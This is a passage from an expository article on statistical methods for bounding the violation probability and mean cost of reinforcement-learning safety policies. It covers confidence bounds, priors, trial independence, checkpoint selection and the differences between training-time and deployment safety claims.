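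Haroon and Fleming suggest a correction, in which the share of certificates that are false is at most the allowed error divided by the share of draws that lead to a certificate. The same reasoning applies to clean records. If half of the policies a laboratory tests have clean records, the bound is wrong for at most 5%/0.5, or 10%, of those. In the 1,000-policy example, only 2.7% have clean records, so the limit exceeds 100%. A customer who receives a clean record should therefore ask how many other policies the vendor tested.

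### A tighter bound that uses a random number

The Clopper-Pearson bound is often higher than it needs to be. If p is 1% and the test has 100 episodes, the lowest possible bound is 2.95%, so the bound is always above the true value, although it only has to be above it 95% of the time.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) use this slack to get a tighter bound in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, which studies robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. A tighter bound would be valuable there because tests on real hardware are slow and researchers commonly report fewer than 50 trials. They add a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to the number of successes and calculate the bound from the sum. Setting U to zero gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. With U random, the bound on the success rate has exactly the stated confidence, and no other bound with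 that confidence underestimates the true success rate by less on average.

One experiment tested a robot arm, trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, on scene changes it had not met in training. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when none of the new objects was red, and in 4 of 50 when there was a second red object. The lower bounds on its success probability were 64.1% and 3.5%. *Physical AI* notes that the 64.1% bound depends on the random draw, U. This draw can only move the bound between the Clopper-Pearson values for 38 and 39 successes.

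It is different when every trial succeeds, because there is no higher count for U to move towards. Setting the number of failures to zero in the equations of Vincent and colleagues gives this upper bound on the failure probability:

p = 1 − (0.05/(1 − U))^(1/n) if U ≤ 0.95, and p = 0 if U > 0.95.

After 100 episodes without a violation, the bound is 2.95% if U is 0, 2.28% if U is 0.5, and 0.69% if U is 0.9. Averaged over U, it is about 2%, a third lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound.

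The confidence level is correct. If the true p is 1%, the bound is too low only when all 100 episodes are clean (probability 0.366) and U is above 0.863 (probability 0.137), which happens 5% of the time.

The randomised method helps on average when k = 0, but all of the improvement comes from U, a random number unrelated to the policy. Two teams with identical clean records would publish different bounds. One team in twenty would publish a bound of zero, even after a single episode, and a team that could redraw U without reporting it could repeat the draw until it got the bound it wanted. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the better choice for a decision about one policy. The randomised method is more useful for planning, and Vincent and colleagues provide software that finds the smallest number of trials for a chosen confidence and tightness.

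### Starting from a prior

Calculating the probability that p is below 3%, given the clean record, requires a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about p before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the record, (1 − p)ⁿ, and rescales the result into a posterior distribution.

The simplest prior is uniform and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior is then a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and n + 1, for which

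P(p ≤ x | n clean episodes) = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹.

With a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability after 100 clean episodes that p is below 2.92%. This is almost the same figure as the Clopper-Pearson bound, which people wrongly interpret as this kind of probability. But the result depends on the prior, and under a uniform prior half of all policies violate in more than half of their episodes. The laboratory in the example tested a very different population, and the claim that p is below 2.92% would have been false for most of its clean records.

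The mean of this posterior is 1/(n + 2), which is also the probability that the next episode contains a violation. Laplace derived this formula, the rule of succession, in the 18th century. After 100 clean episodes it gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds would be far higher for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a mechanical stop keeps a robot arm away from people has better evidence of safety than any number of clean episodes could provide.

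Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After 100 episodes without a violation, it gives a 95% upper limit of 1.90% and a mean of 0.50%. This limit is about a third lower than the one from the uniform prior, although both priors are standard ways to represent having little information. A third candidate, with density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), gives no valid posterior when there are no violations, because the total weight near zero is infinite.

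Informative priors make a much larger difference. A Beta prior with parameters 1 and 1,000 has the same effect on the 95% limit as 1,000 episodes without a violation. After 100 observed episodes without a violation, the limit is 0.27%, but ten-elevenths of the evidence behind it is assumed by the prior. That may be justified if the prior summarises earlier tests of the same policy, but readers need to see both the prior and the new results.

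A standard posterior can also be badly wrong when people look at it only after a favourable result. Each time Haroon and Fleming issued a certificate, they calculated the posterior probability that it was false. This probability averaged 4%, but 43% of the certificates were actually false. Haroon and Fleming explain that a certificate is issued precisely when the sample looks cleaner than the data it was drawn from.

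### Assuming only part of a prior

Few engineers could justify an exact prior distribution for p, but many could support a single statement about it, for example that earlier evidence makes them 90% sure that p is at most 0.1%. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software, requires only such a statement. Of all the priors consistent with the statement, the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

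Suppose that the requirement is a p of at most 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, the worst value that the statement allows, and the other 10% just above 1%, where the policy fails the requirement but is most likely to have a clean record. Write θ for the stated belief, ε for the value it refers to and b for the requirement. After n clean episodes, the probability that the policy meets the requirement is at least

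θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, this is 96% after 100 clean episodes and over 99% after 299. With θ = 0.5, it is 71% and 94% after the same numbers of episodes. The method is no use to an engineer who will not commit to any statement, because the most pessimistic prior then puts all of its weight just above 1%, and no number of clean episodes can shift it.

The most controversial statement of this kind is that p may be exactly zero. Suppose that someone gives a policy a 10% chance of being perfect and spreads the other 90% evenly over all values of p. After 100 clean episodes, the probability that the policy is perfect rises to 92%. If they instead assume that an imperfect policy would violate in 0.1% of episodes, the same record raises the probability from 10% to only 11%. The first result is much higher because, under the first assumption, imperfect policies violate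 in half of their episodes on average. A run of 100 clean episodes easily rules out policies that bad, but it can hardly distinguish a perfect policy from a very good one.

Those who defend a prior that gives some probability to p = 0 point out that the usual alternatives are not neutral either. Uniform and Jeffreys priors give p = 0 a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Yet some designs do make violations impossible. A mechanical stop can do this, and Ma and colleagues' theorem rules out violations under certain conditions. Believing that p = 0 because of the theorem means believing that its conditions hold for this robot, and engineers can examine those conditions one at a time.

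Critics reply that a trained neural network usually comes with no such argument. Training reduces cost but does not show that it is zero in every state, and no algorithm in *SB-TRPO* came close to zero cost on the harder tasks. A vendor that chooses θ also has a conflict of interest, because episodes without violations do little to correct a belief that is too high.

The critics are right when the only evidence for a policy's safety is its training and its test record. Evaluators should then report the Clopper-Pearson bound and give no weight to the possibility that the policy is perfect. A positive θ is reasonable when a proof or a physical limit supports it. Anyone who uses one should state its value and the reasons for it, so that others can repeat the calculation with their own value.

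### Bounding the mean cost

Benchmarks usually ask whether the mean cost is within a budget, and a clean record supports less about the mean than people might expect. The reason is that a rare episode can be very expensive. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each can cost up to 1, the cost of an episode can reach M = 1,000. The mean is then at most M times the probability of any cost, so with 95% confidence

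E[C] ≤ M × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)).

For 100 episodes with no cost, this gives 1,000 × 2.95%, or 29.5, which is above the common budget of 25. No method can give a tighter bound at this confidence level without further assumptions. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 2.95% of episodes and none in the rest has a mean cost of 29.5, but still produces 100 cost-free episodes in a row 5% of the time. Showing that the mean is 25 or less at the same confidence level takes 119 cost-free episodes.

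The upper bound on the mean cost is higher if "no violations" means only that no episode cost more than 25. Every ordinary episode could then cost the full 25, and the rare ones 1,000. After 100 episodes, the count alone would not rule out a mean of 53.8, more than twice the budget of 25.

When episodes have different costs, evaluators need a method that uses the costs themselves. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution between 0 and M:

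E[C] ≤ C̄ + M √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where C̄ is the observed mean cost and δ the allowed chance of error. The margin after C̄ depends on the range M and ignores how much the costs vary. At their confidence level, 10,000 episodes and a range of 1,000 give a margin of 15. In one set of runs the walker's mean cost was 29.78, and the upper bound was therefore 44.78. They apply the same inequality to reward with a much wider range, and there it gives almost no information. A policy with an average reward of 21.72 on SafetyPointGoal gets a guaranteed average of only −278.27.

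The empirical-Bernstein bound, in the version by Maurer and Pontil, also uses the sample variance V:

E[C] ≤ C̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The first margin shrinks when the costs are similar. The second allows for expensive episodes that the sample may have missed, and it falls in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's margin falls only with the square root of n. The difference is clear for a record in which every episode cost nothing:

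| Cost-free episodes | From the violation probability | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.5 | 86.9 | 122.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 27.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 12.2 |

These are upper bounds on the mean at 95% confidence, with episode costs of up to 1,000. The first method is best here, but it treats any episode with a cost as if that cost were 1,000, so it becomes useless once small costs are common. The empirical-Bernstein bound handles small costs well if the sample is large enough.

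Haroon and Fleming used this bound to test finished policies on fifteen tasks. They found that 100 episodes were too few, because the term for unseen high-cost episodes dominated the bound however low the observed costs were. So they ran 2,000 new episodes for each of five training seeds per task. They also fixed M at 1,000 in advance. If they had set M to the largest cost in the sample, the bound would have been zero whenever no costs were observed, as it is with the normal approximation.

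Twelve of the fifteen tasks had an observed mean cost within the budget, and on ten of those the 90% upper bound was also within it for every seed. On the other two, the bound exceeded the budget for different reasons. The policies for CarButton2 had a mean cost of 18.4, but the bound for the worst seed was 26.1, just above the budget of 25. A longer test might well have brought it below. On PointCircle1 the mean over all seeds was 21.0, but two of the five policies had mean costs of 59.1 and 27.6, so more episodes would only have confirmed that those two were over budget.

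## Which episodes count as independent trials

The n in the bound has to count independent trials of a single policy that the team fixed in advance. A single test log might contain 1,500,000 simulator steps, 1,500 episodes, 50 arena layouts and five training seeds. If the log shows no violations, the upper bound ranges from 0.0002% when the evaluator counts steps to 45% when the evaluator counts seeds. Two episodes are independent if, for a given policy and test distribution, the outcome of one would not change the probability of a violation in the other.

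### Steps and episodes

Steps within an episode are not independent trials, because the robot's position at step 501 is almost the same as at step 500. Suppose a policy drives safely in 97% of layouts, but in the other 3% it immediately enters a hazard and stays there. It is then in a hazard for 3% of all steps. An evaluator who runs ten episodes of 1,000 steps has a 74% chance of seeing no violations. If that happens, counting each step as a trial gives 10,000 trials, and the rule of three puts the upper bound at 0.03% per step, a hundredth of the true value. Counting each episode as a trial gives an exact upper bound of 26% per episode, which is above the true 3%.

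Counting steps instead of episodes does not tighten the upper bound on the violation rate per episode. Multiplying 0.03% per step by the 1,000 steps in an episode gives 30%, the same bound that the rule of three gives for ten episodes.

### Repeated layouts

At the start of each episode, a simulator uses a random number, the reset seed, to place the robot and the hazards. If the policy always responds to the same observation with the same action, and nothing in the simulator is random after the reset, a second run with the same seed repeats the first exactly. If there is only one start state, the number of independent trials, n, is 1 no matter how many times the evaluator runs the policy, so the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is still 95% after a million clean runs.

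The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a test script cycles through a fixed list of reset seeds. With 50 seeds and 1,000 episodes, n is 50 and the bound is 5.8%, not the 0.3% obtained by counting every episode. GS and colleagues avoided this by drawing fresh start states, and in their noise-free runs independence depends only on those states.

However, no statistics are needed if the robot will only ever meet those 50 layouts and everything after the reset is as deterministic in use as it was in the test, because the test has then covered every case. These conditions can hold in a game but are very unlikely to hold for a physical robot.

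Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so repeated runs of one layout can end differently. Such runs carry some new information, but less than runs on new layouts. Suppose that each of several layouts has m episodes, and that ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes on the same layout. It is 0 if the layout makes no difference and 1 if episodes on the same layout always end alike. If a single outcome has variance σ², the sum of the m outcomes on one layout has variance

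mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 episodes on 50 layouts, m is 20. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the effective n is 95 and the upper bound after zero violations is 3.1%. This bound is approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no violations. In this example the approximation is close to the exact bound, which is 2.9% if a small share of layouts each cause a violation half of the time and the rest never do.

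An evaluator can't estimate ρ, the correlation between outcomes in the same layout, from a record with no violations, because every outcome is the same. The evaluator has to take ρ from earlier tests that included failures, or assume it is 1 and count each layout as one trial.

Tests on real robots suggest that ρ can be large. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had two robot arms fold a T-shirt from five starting arrangements, with five runs from each. One policy succeeded in 18 of the 25 runs. It succeeded in every run from three of the arrangements, but in only three of the ten runs from the other two. Depending on how those three successes were split between the two arrangements, ρ is between about 0.57 and 0.75, so the 25 runs gave about as much information as six to eight independent ones. This estimate of ρ is rough because there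 were only five arrangements, but it is well above zero.

Episodes can also share conditions that nobody recorded. After their laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran the same policy eight more times from four of the same arrangements, where it had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. It failed all eight. If the runs were independent and the success rate were still 65%, all eight would fail in about one of every 4,400 such tests, so some change in the room probably affected every run. A hardware test completed in one afternoon may therefore be only one trial of the conditions that vary between afternoons, such as the light or camera position.

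Kress-Gazit and colleagues repeated the arrangements because they were comparing policies, and they recommend giving each policy the same starting conditions so that none wins by drawing easier ones. But when a test aims to bound the violation probability of a single policy, a given number of runs gives the tightest bound if every run starts from a new arrangement and the runs are spread over several days.

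### One policy or the whole algorithm

Episodes can be independent trials of a policy without being independent trials of the algorithm that trained it. If a customer installs one trained network, each episode run with that network can count as a trial. But an engineer who plans to train a new policy for every site needs to know how often training produces an unsafe policy, so each training run counts as one trial.

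Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of sample in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, JointSAC, learns a single value that combines reward and safety, while a second network learns to push the robot so that it falls or exceeds a speed limit. In three of the 11 simulated tasks, the machine has to stay upright, and in the other eight, a walking or hopping robot also has to stay below a speed limit. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1. For each task, they trained five policies with different seeds and ran each policy for 300 episodes, using 1,500 different reset seeds in all.

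If all 1,500 episodes on a task had been clean, the bounds would have been as follows:

| Claim about | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| the average violation probability of the five policies | 1,500 episodes | 0.2% |
| the violation probability of one of these policies | 300 episodes | 1.0% |
| the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy | 5 training runs | 45% |

The last bound is high because five training runs in a row would still produce safe policies 5% of the time if 45% of runs produced unsafe ones. This bound also assumes that 300 episodes always expose an unsafe policy. If "unsafe" means a violation probability above 1%, a few unsafe policies will pass the test, and the bound rises to 47%.

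Only more training runs would lower the 45% bound, even if each policy ran for 30,000 episodes. It takes 29 clean runs to bring the bound below 10% and 59 to bring it to 5%. Rao and colleagues needed up to four days for training, which is a good reason for papers to stop at five seeds, but five clean runs still leave the bound at 45%.

Seven of the eleven tasks had a mean cost of 0.00, though up to seven unsafe steps in 1,500 episodes would still round to that figure. The other four had small positive means. The largest was 0.03 ± 0.08 on Hopper-v4, in which a one-legged robot has to stay upright as it hops.

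The ± 0.08 must be the spread between the five policies, because costs are whole numbers, and single episodes with a mean cost of 0.03 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.15. Five averages with a mean of 0.03 can only differ by that much if one policy is responsible for nearly all of the cost, at about 0.17 per episode, and the other four have almost none. A fall ends the episode in this task, so an episode presumably costs at most 1, which means that one policy fell in about one episode in six. The 3% average therefore describes none of the five policies, and a customer would get either a policy that hardly ever fell in the test or one that fell often.

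PPO-Lagrangian, a comparison algorithm, is a more extreme case. Its mean cost was 0.60 ± 0.55 on a pole-balancing task where no mean cost in the results exceeds 1. These figures are consistent with three policies that failed in every episode and two that never failed. If so, episodes from the same policy always end the same way, so ρ is 1, the design effect is 300, and the 1,500 episodes provide as much information as five independent trials.

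The 45% bound also assumes that the training seeds are a random sample. Rao and colleagues used seeds 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 because earlier algorithms were reportedly stable on them. This choice may not have helped JointSAC much, since there is little reason to expect a seed that suits one algorithm to suit another. The tuning is a bigger concern. JointSAC multiplies its safety margin by a scale factor, and for each task Rao and colleagues picked the largest factor that caused no violations or instability. If they judged this on the training runs they report, the low costs are partly a result of that choice. They also set the strength of the pushes just below the level at which every algorithm had many violations, so the results apply to pushes up to that strength.

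### Certificates for finished policies

Haroon and Fleming bound the mean cost and also calculate exact bounds on the chance that a finished policy exceeds its cost budget. They reason that a finished policy is a fixed function, so its test episodes are independent draws from the task's start states, and the number over budget follows a binomial distribution. The exact bound can then be calculated from only whether each episode went over budget.

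In one evaluation, each policy was run for 100 episodes and the results were pooled across the five seeds of each task. For the main method, the 90% upper bound on the chance of exceeding the budget ranged from 0.5% on the Ant task to 86.7% on PointCircle2. The Ant figure is the bound for 500 episodes with none over budget. Haroon and Fleming point out that a pooled bound describes a policy picked at random from the five, and that the bound for any particular policy is looser. For a single Ant policy with none of its 100 episodes over budget, the bound is 2.3%.

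The separate bounds also don't give 90% confidence that the bounds for all 75 policies (fifteen tasks with five seeds each) hold at once. Each bound has up to a 10% chance of being wrong, so on average as many as seven or eight of the 75 could be wrong.

The 2,000-episode test of the mean cost used the same 75 policies as the original 100-episode tests, without retraining. The verdict was the same for every task, including the three that were over budget. This supports the original verdicts, but only on whether the mean cost was within budget, which was the criterion for counting a task as safe. On most tasks the mean was well clear of the budget, so 100 episodes per policy were enough to judge this, but they would not be enough to detect rare violations. Because the second evaluation reused the same policies, it also provides no new evidence about what another training run would produce.

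The longer test showed more clearly which policies were unsafe. Fifteen of the 75 had a mean cost above the budget. Thirteen of these were on the three unsafe tasks, and the other two were on PointCircle1. For eight of the fifteen, even the median episode was over budget, so a test of five episodes would include at least one over-budget episode at least 31 times out of 32. One of the PointCircle1 policies had a median cost of 54 against a budget of 25, so it was usually unsafe. The other had a median of 14, but a minority of high-cost episodes pushed its mean over budget.

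Haroon and Fleming checked whether they could identify the bad policies without running them. Three properties of the training data, including its size and its share of unsafe recordings, each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost. They conclude that only running a policy can reveal a bad seed. On PointCircle1, a team that tested three good policies and then shipped the fourth untested would have had no warning that it was bad.

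### Picking the cleanest checkpoint

During training, teams save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and later choose one to release. Suppose that a team has 20 checkpoints, that each violates in 2% of episodes, and that the team tests each one on 50 episodes of its own. A checkpoint has a 36% chance of a clean test. The chance that at least one of the 20 is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.98⁵⁰)²⁰ = 99.99%,

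and on average seven are. The team can almost always present a checkpoint with no violations, even though all of them are equally unsafe.

In this example, the usual bound for 50 clean episodes, 5.8%, is true because it is above 2%. But the method's error rate can now exceed the stated 5%. If all 20 checkpoints had a violation probability just above 5.8%, each would have a 5% chance of a clean test, and the team would have a 64% chance of finding at least one clean checkpoint and publishing a false bound for it.

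The simplest remedy is to use the 50 episodes only to choose a checkpoint, then test that checkpoint on new episodes with new reset seeds. Only the new episodes count towards the bound. A checkpoint that violates in 2% of episodes has about a 0.2% chance of passing the 299-episode test for a 1% limit, regardless of its results in the first 50 episodes. If the checkpoint fails, the team cannot simply repeat the test on the runner-up with new episodes, because that would be another round of selection.

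Alternatively, the team can keep the original episodes and apply a stricter error limit to each checkpoint. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates, which gives 0.25% each for 20 checkpoints at an overall 5%. It is valid even if the checkpoints' results are correlated, as when the team tests all of them on the same layouts. After 50 clean episodes, the corrected bound is 11.3%. Lowering it to the original 5.8% takes 100 clean episodes for each checkpoint, or 2,000 in total. Choosing a checkpoint first and then running 50 fresh episodes on it gives the same bound with 1,050 in total, so the fresh test usually needs fewer episodes when the team only wants to release one policy.

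Bonferroni is more useful when a paper makes claims about several tasks. With 11 tasks and 1,500 clean episodes on each, the corrected bound is 0.36%, compared with 0.2% for a single task. A paper needs this correction if it reports a bound for whichever tasks turned out clean, but not if the researchers decided beforehand to claim only that every task's violation rate is below 0.2%, and to claim it only if every task is clean. If that claim is false, at least one task has a rate of 0.2% or more, and that task has at most a 5% chance of a clean record.

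A team can also fix the order of its claims before the test, test them one at a time at the full error level, and stop at the first that fails. The overall error rate stays at the stated level because a false claim can pass only if the first false one on the list passes. Haroon and Fleming use this procedure to choose among twelve thresholds for selecting training data. On PointGoal1, using Bonferroni instead would have cut the share of samples that led to a certificate from 65% to 30%. But a failure on the first claim ends the test, so the method works well only when the team can guess which claim is most likely to hold.

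### When to stop testing

The calculation so far assumes that the team chose n before the test, but the bound remains valid if the team stops early without having seen a violation. If the true violation probability is p, the published bound is false only if the team has seen so many clean episodes in a row that a policy with that p would produce them less than 5% of the time. The chance of this is at most 5%, whenever the team decides to stop.

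The ordinary bound does not account for a team that responds to a violation by running more episodes until the violation looks insignificant, or by dismissing the first episodes as a warm-up and restarting the count.

A sequential test lets the team continue after a violation without losing its error rate. Let b be the limit that the team wants to establish, say 1%, and let q be a smaller probability that it picks in advance, say 0.1%. The team starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every episode:

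- after a clean episode, multiply the score by (1 − q)/(1 − b), or about 1.009
- after a violation, multiply it by q/b, or 0.1.

If the true violation probability is exactly b, the average multiplier is

(1 − b) × (1 − q)/(1 − b) + b × q/b = (1 − q) + q = 1.

If the true probability is higher than b, the average is below 1. The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays a game that is fair or worse. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. The team can look at the score after every episode, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%.

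With no violations, the sequential test takes 332 episodes, compared with 299 for a test of fixed length. Each violation requires about 254 additional clean episodes, so the sequential test needs 587 episodes if one occurs, whereas a fixed plan that allows one violation needs only 473. The advantage of the sequential test is that the team does not have to guess beforehand how many violations to allow. If q is zero, the first violation permanently reduces the score to zero, and the method becomes the ordinary 299-episode test.

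### Retraining after a violation

Many teams respond to a violation by retraining the policy and testing the new version. Suppose a team wants 100 clean episodes, restarts the count with a retrained policy after each violation, and publishes an upper bound of 2.95% on the violation rate from the last run. Suppose retraining achieves nothing, and every version violates in 4% of episodes. Each version then has a 1.7% chance of passing, so the team needs 59 versions on average, but only about 1,460 test episodes, because each test stops at the first violation. A team that persists will always end with a clean run, so getting one is no evidence that the policy improved.

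Few teams would retrain 59 times, but the error rate rises quickly. If every version is just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes a test with a nominal error rate of 5% is 23% after five versions and 40% after ten.

The 5% error rate applies to a policy that the team would have reported on whether it passed or failed. Here the team retrained every version that failed, so customers see only the one that passed. This selection affects the error rate even if retraining really fixed the problem, in which case the earlier policies' violations are weak evidence about the released one. An engineer who found and removed the cause of a violation has good reason to trust the new version, but that reason comes from the diagnosis, which should be reported alongside the test result.

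The correction requires few extra episodes if the team plans for it. The team can allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later version, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To support a limit of 1%, the first version then needs 368 clean episodes, the second 437 and the third 505. Each later version needs about 69 more episodes than the one before, which is very little in a simulator. To check the calculation, the customer has to know how many versions the team tested.

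Every round also needs new reset seeds. Engineers often add the layouts that caused a violation to the training data. If the next test reuses those layouts, the policy may pass because it has learned them. The test episodes are then no longer independent of the policy, and neither a smaller error allowance nor a longer test on the same layouts can make the bound valid.

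## Violations during training and violations after deployment

An upper bound on the violation probability applies only to the policy that produced the test episodes. The third premise of the deployment argument is that this policy is deployed unchanged. This is easy to get wrong in reinforcement learning because training produces a long sequence of policies, usually adds random noise to their actions, and sometimes runs them behind a safety filter.

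### Three claims that share a name

Papers use "zero violation" for three different claims:

- **No unsafe event while learning.** Researchers count the violations of every policy that ran during training, with the noise and any filter switched on.
- **No unsafe event by the frozen policy.** They stop training, fix the policy, and count violations in new episodes.
- **Expected cost within budget.** They prove a theorem about an algorithm, under stated assumptions, without counting any episodes.

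A team that trains a robot among people needs a training record with no violations, while a customer who buys a finished policy needs such a record from the frozen policy. The rule of three applies directly only to the frozen policy's record.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about expected cost. The setting has finitely many states and actions, and the algorithm starts without knowing the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. It is given one strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost per episode, c⁰, is below the budget τ.

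The algorithm first runs the safe policy repeatedly and uses the recorded results to estimate the cost of each action. It adds a margin to each estimate that shrinks as it gathers more data, so rarely tried actions get high estimates. Once the padded estimate for the safe policy falls below (τ + c⁰)/2, the algorithm runs the policy that appears most rewarding among those whose padded cost is within the budget τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the padded costs are never below the true costs, and every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget.

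This safety has a price in reward. The total reward lost, compared with the best policy within budget, grows with the square root of the number of episodes and is larger when c⁰ is close to τ. The algorithm may also spend a long time repeating the safe policy. If the gap τ − c⁰ is at most 1, the proof limits this phase to a number of episodes that grows as

H⁴ × S³ × A / (τ − c⁰)²,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 steps, ten states, four actions and a gap of 1, this is 640 million before constants and logarithms. It is a worst-case limit, and the phase could be much shorter in practice.

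Avoiding violations during training is hard without a known safe policy. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that an algorithm with no prior knowledge cannot tell that an action is unsafe before trying it.

The theorem allows unsafe events even when training starts from a safe policy. Costs cannot be negative, so a policy's expected cost can be strictly below the budget only if the budget is positive. If a collision has a cost of 1, an episode can contain at most one collision, and the budget is 0.1, a training run of 1,000 episodes could include about 100 collisions and still have zero violations in the theorem's sense.

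### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

Liu and colleagues' theorem at least covers every episode separately. Many others limit only a running total. Their own second algorithm, for the case where a strictly safe policy exists but nobody knows it, keeps the quantity

max(0, Σ (E[Cₖ] − τ))

below a constant, however many episodes the algorithm runs. E[Cₖ] is the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, and the sum runs over all episodes. An episode below budget contributes a negative term, which can cancel an episode above budget.

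For example, suppose that the budget is 25 and that training alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 45 and one with an expected cost of 5. After 1,000 episodes, the differences between expected cost and budget sum to zero. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) contrasts this "cancel" measure with a "hard" one, Σ max(0, E[Cₖ] − τ), which counts only the amounts over budget. Here the hard measure is 500 × 20, or 10,000. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues write in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that they do not consider such cancelling safe in practice, and they give an algorithm whose hard total grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

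Lagrangian training can produce this kind of alternation. After each round it updates the penalty λ on cost by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d)),

where C̄ is the measured mean cost, d the budget and η a step size. The policy therefore becomes more cautious after going over budget and bolder after falling below it. A training curve averaged over these swings can lie exactly on the budget while half of the policies behind it are over it. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, earlier guarantees for such algorithms cover only the average policy. It proves a stronger result for a modified algorithm, under which the share of episodes over budget shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

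A customer receives one policy rather than the average. In the alternating example, that policy has an expected cost of 45 or 5, depending on when the team stopped training. Stopping where the curve is low doesn't solve this, because it is another case of picking the cleanest checkpoint.

### Switching off the noise

During training, a policy usually draws each action at random from a range around its current best estimate of the right action, so that the algorithm can find better ones. During testing, researchers often remove this randomness and use the best estimate itself.

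Removing the noise for testing can make a policy look much safer. Suppose a walking robot has a speed limit of 1 metre per second and walks at 0.9 without noise. During training, noise varies its speed at each step with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it exceeds the limit on about 16% of steps, or roughly 159 times in a 1,000-step episode. In testing, without the noise, it never exceeds the limit. The training and test records are both correct despite this difference.

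Removing randomness can also make a policy more dangerous. Suppose a robot's policy passes an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. Replacing that random choice with the average direction will send the robot straight into the obstacle. The test therefore has to choose actions the same way the deployed system does.

### A filter that is there only in training

A safety filter can keep training free of violations even when the policy behind it is unsafe. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces S-3PO, an algorithm meant to train a policy behind a filter so that the policy stays safe after the filter is removed.

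At every training step, S-3PO's filter uses a simulator to predict where the proposed action would lead. If the action would raise a danger score φ too far, the filter substitutes the nearest action that would not. S-3PO then assigns the policy an "imaginary cost", the difference between the danger scores for the proposed action and its substitute. This lets the policy learn how bad its proposal was without the robot carrying it out.

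Sun and colleagues tested the policy without the filter for 10,000 steps after every round of training. They compared S-3PO with TRPO trained behind the same filter but without the imaginary cost. The table gives the mean episodic cost in the final round for five of their nine tasks, averaged over two training seeds.

| Task | S-3PO, filter on | S-3PO, filter off | TRPO, filter on | TRPO, filter off |
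|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, eight hazards | 0.0000 | 0.1710 | 0.0152 | 0.0865 |
| Wheeled robot, eight pillars | 0.0000 | 0.0147 | 0.0709 | 0.6910 |
| Swimmer, one hazard | 0.0001 | 0.0313 | 0.0000 | 0.2595 |
| Four-legged walker, one hazard | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.3516 | 0.3831 |
| Two-legged walker, one hazard | 0.2665 | 0.3437 | 0.2060 | 0.3544 |

The problem is clearest in TRPO's results on the swimmer, where the cost was zero with the filter and 0.26 without it. The zero was therefore a result of the policy and the filter together. S-3PO reduced the unfiltered cost to 0.03. On the eight-pillar task, each step in contact with a pillar adds 1 to the cost, so a mean of 0.0147 implies contact in at most about 1.5% of episodes. With eight hazards, however, S-3PO did worse than TRPO when neither used the filter, though two seeds are too few to tell whether that reversal is real.

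S-3PO's final training cost was 0.0000 on seven of the nine tasks, and on three of those seven it was positive without the filter. The results do not fully support Sun and colleagues' description of the training as free of violations. The two-legged walker had a clear training cost, and the average cost over all of training was also above zero on the eight-pillar task, at 0.0002. If that is an average per step, as is customary, the agent was in contact with a pillar for roughly 1,200 of the six million training steps.

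A lemma in the same paper gives a condition under which a safety record obtained with the filter also holds without it. If the world is deterministic and the policy never incurs imaginary cost from a given safe starting state, the filter never acts, so removing it changes nothing. The condition must hold for every episode the policy could produce, but the algorithm controls the imaginary cost only on average. After a single intervention, the filtered and unfiltered episodes can diverge.

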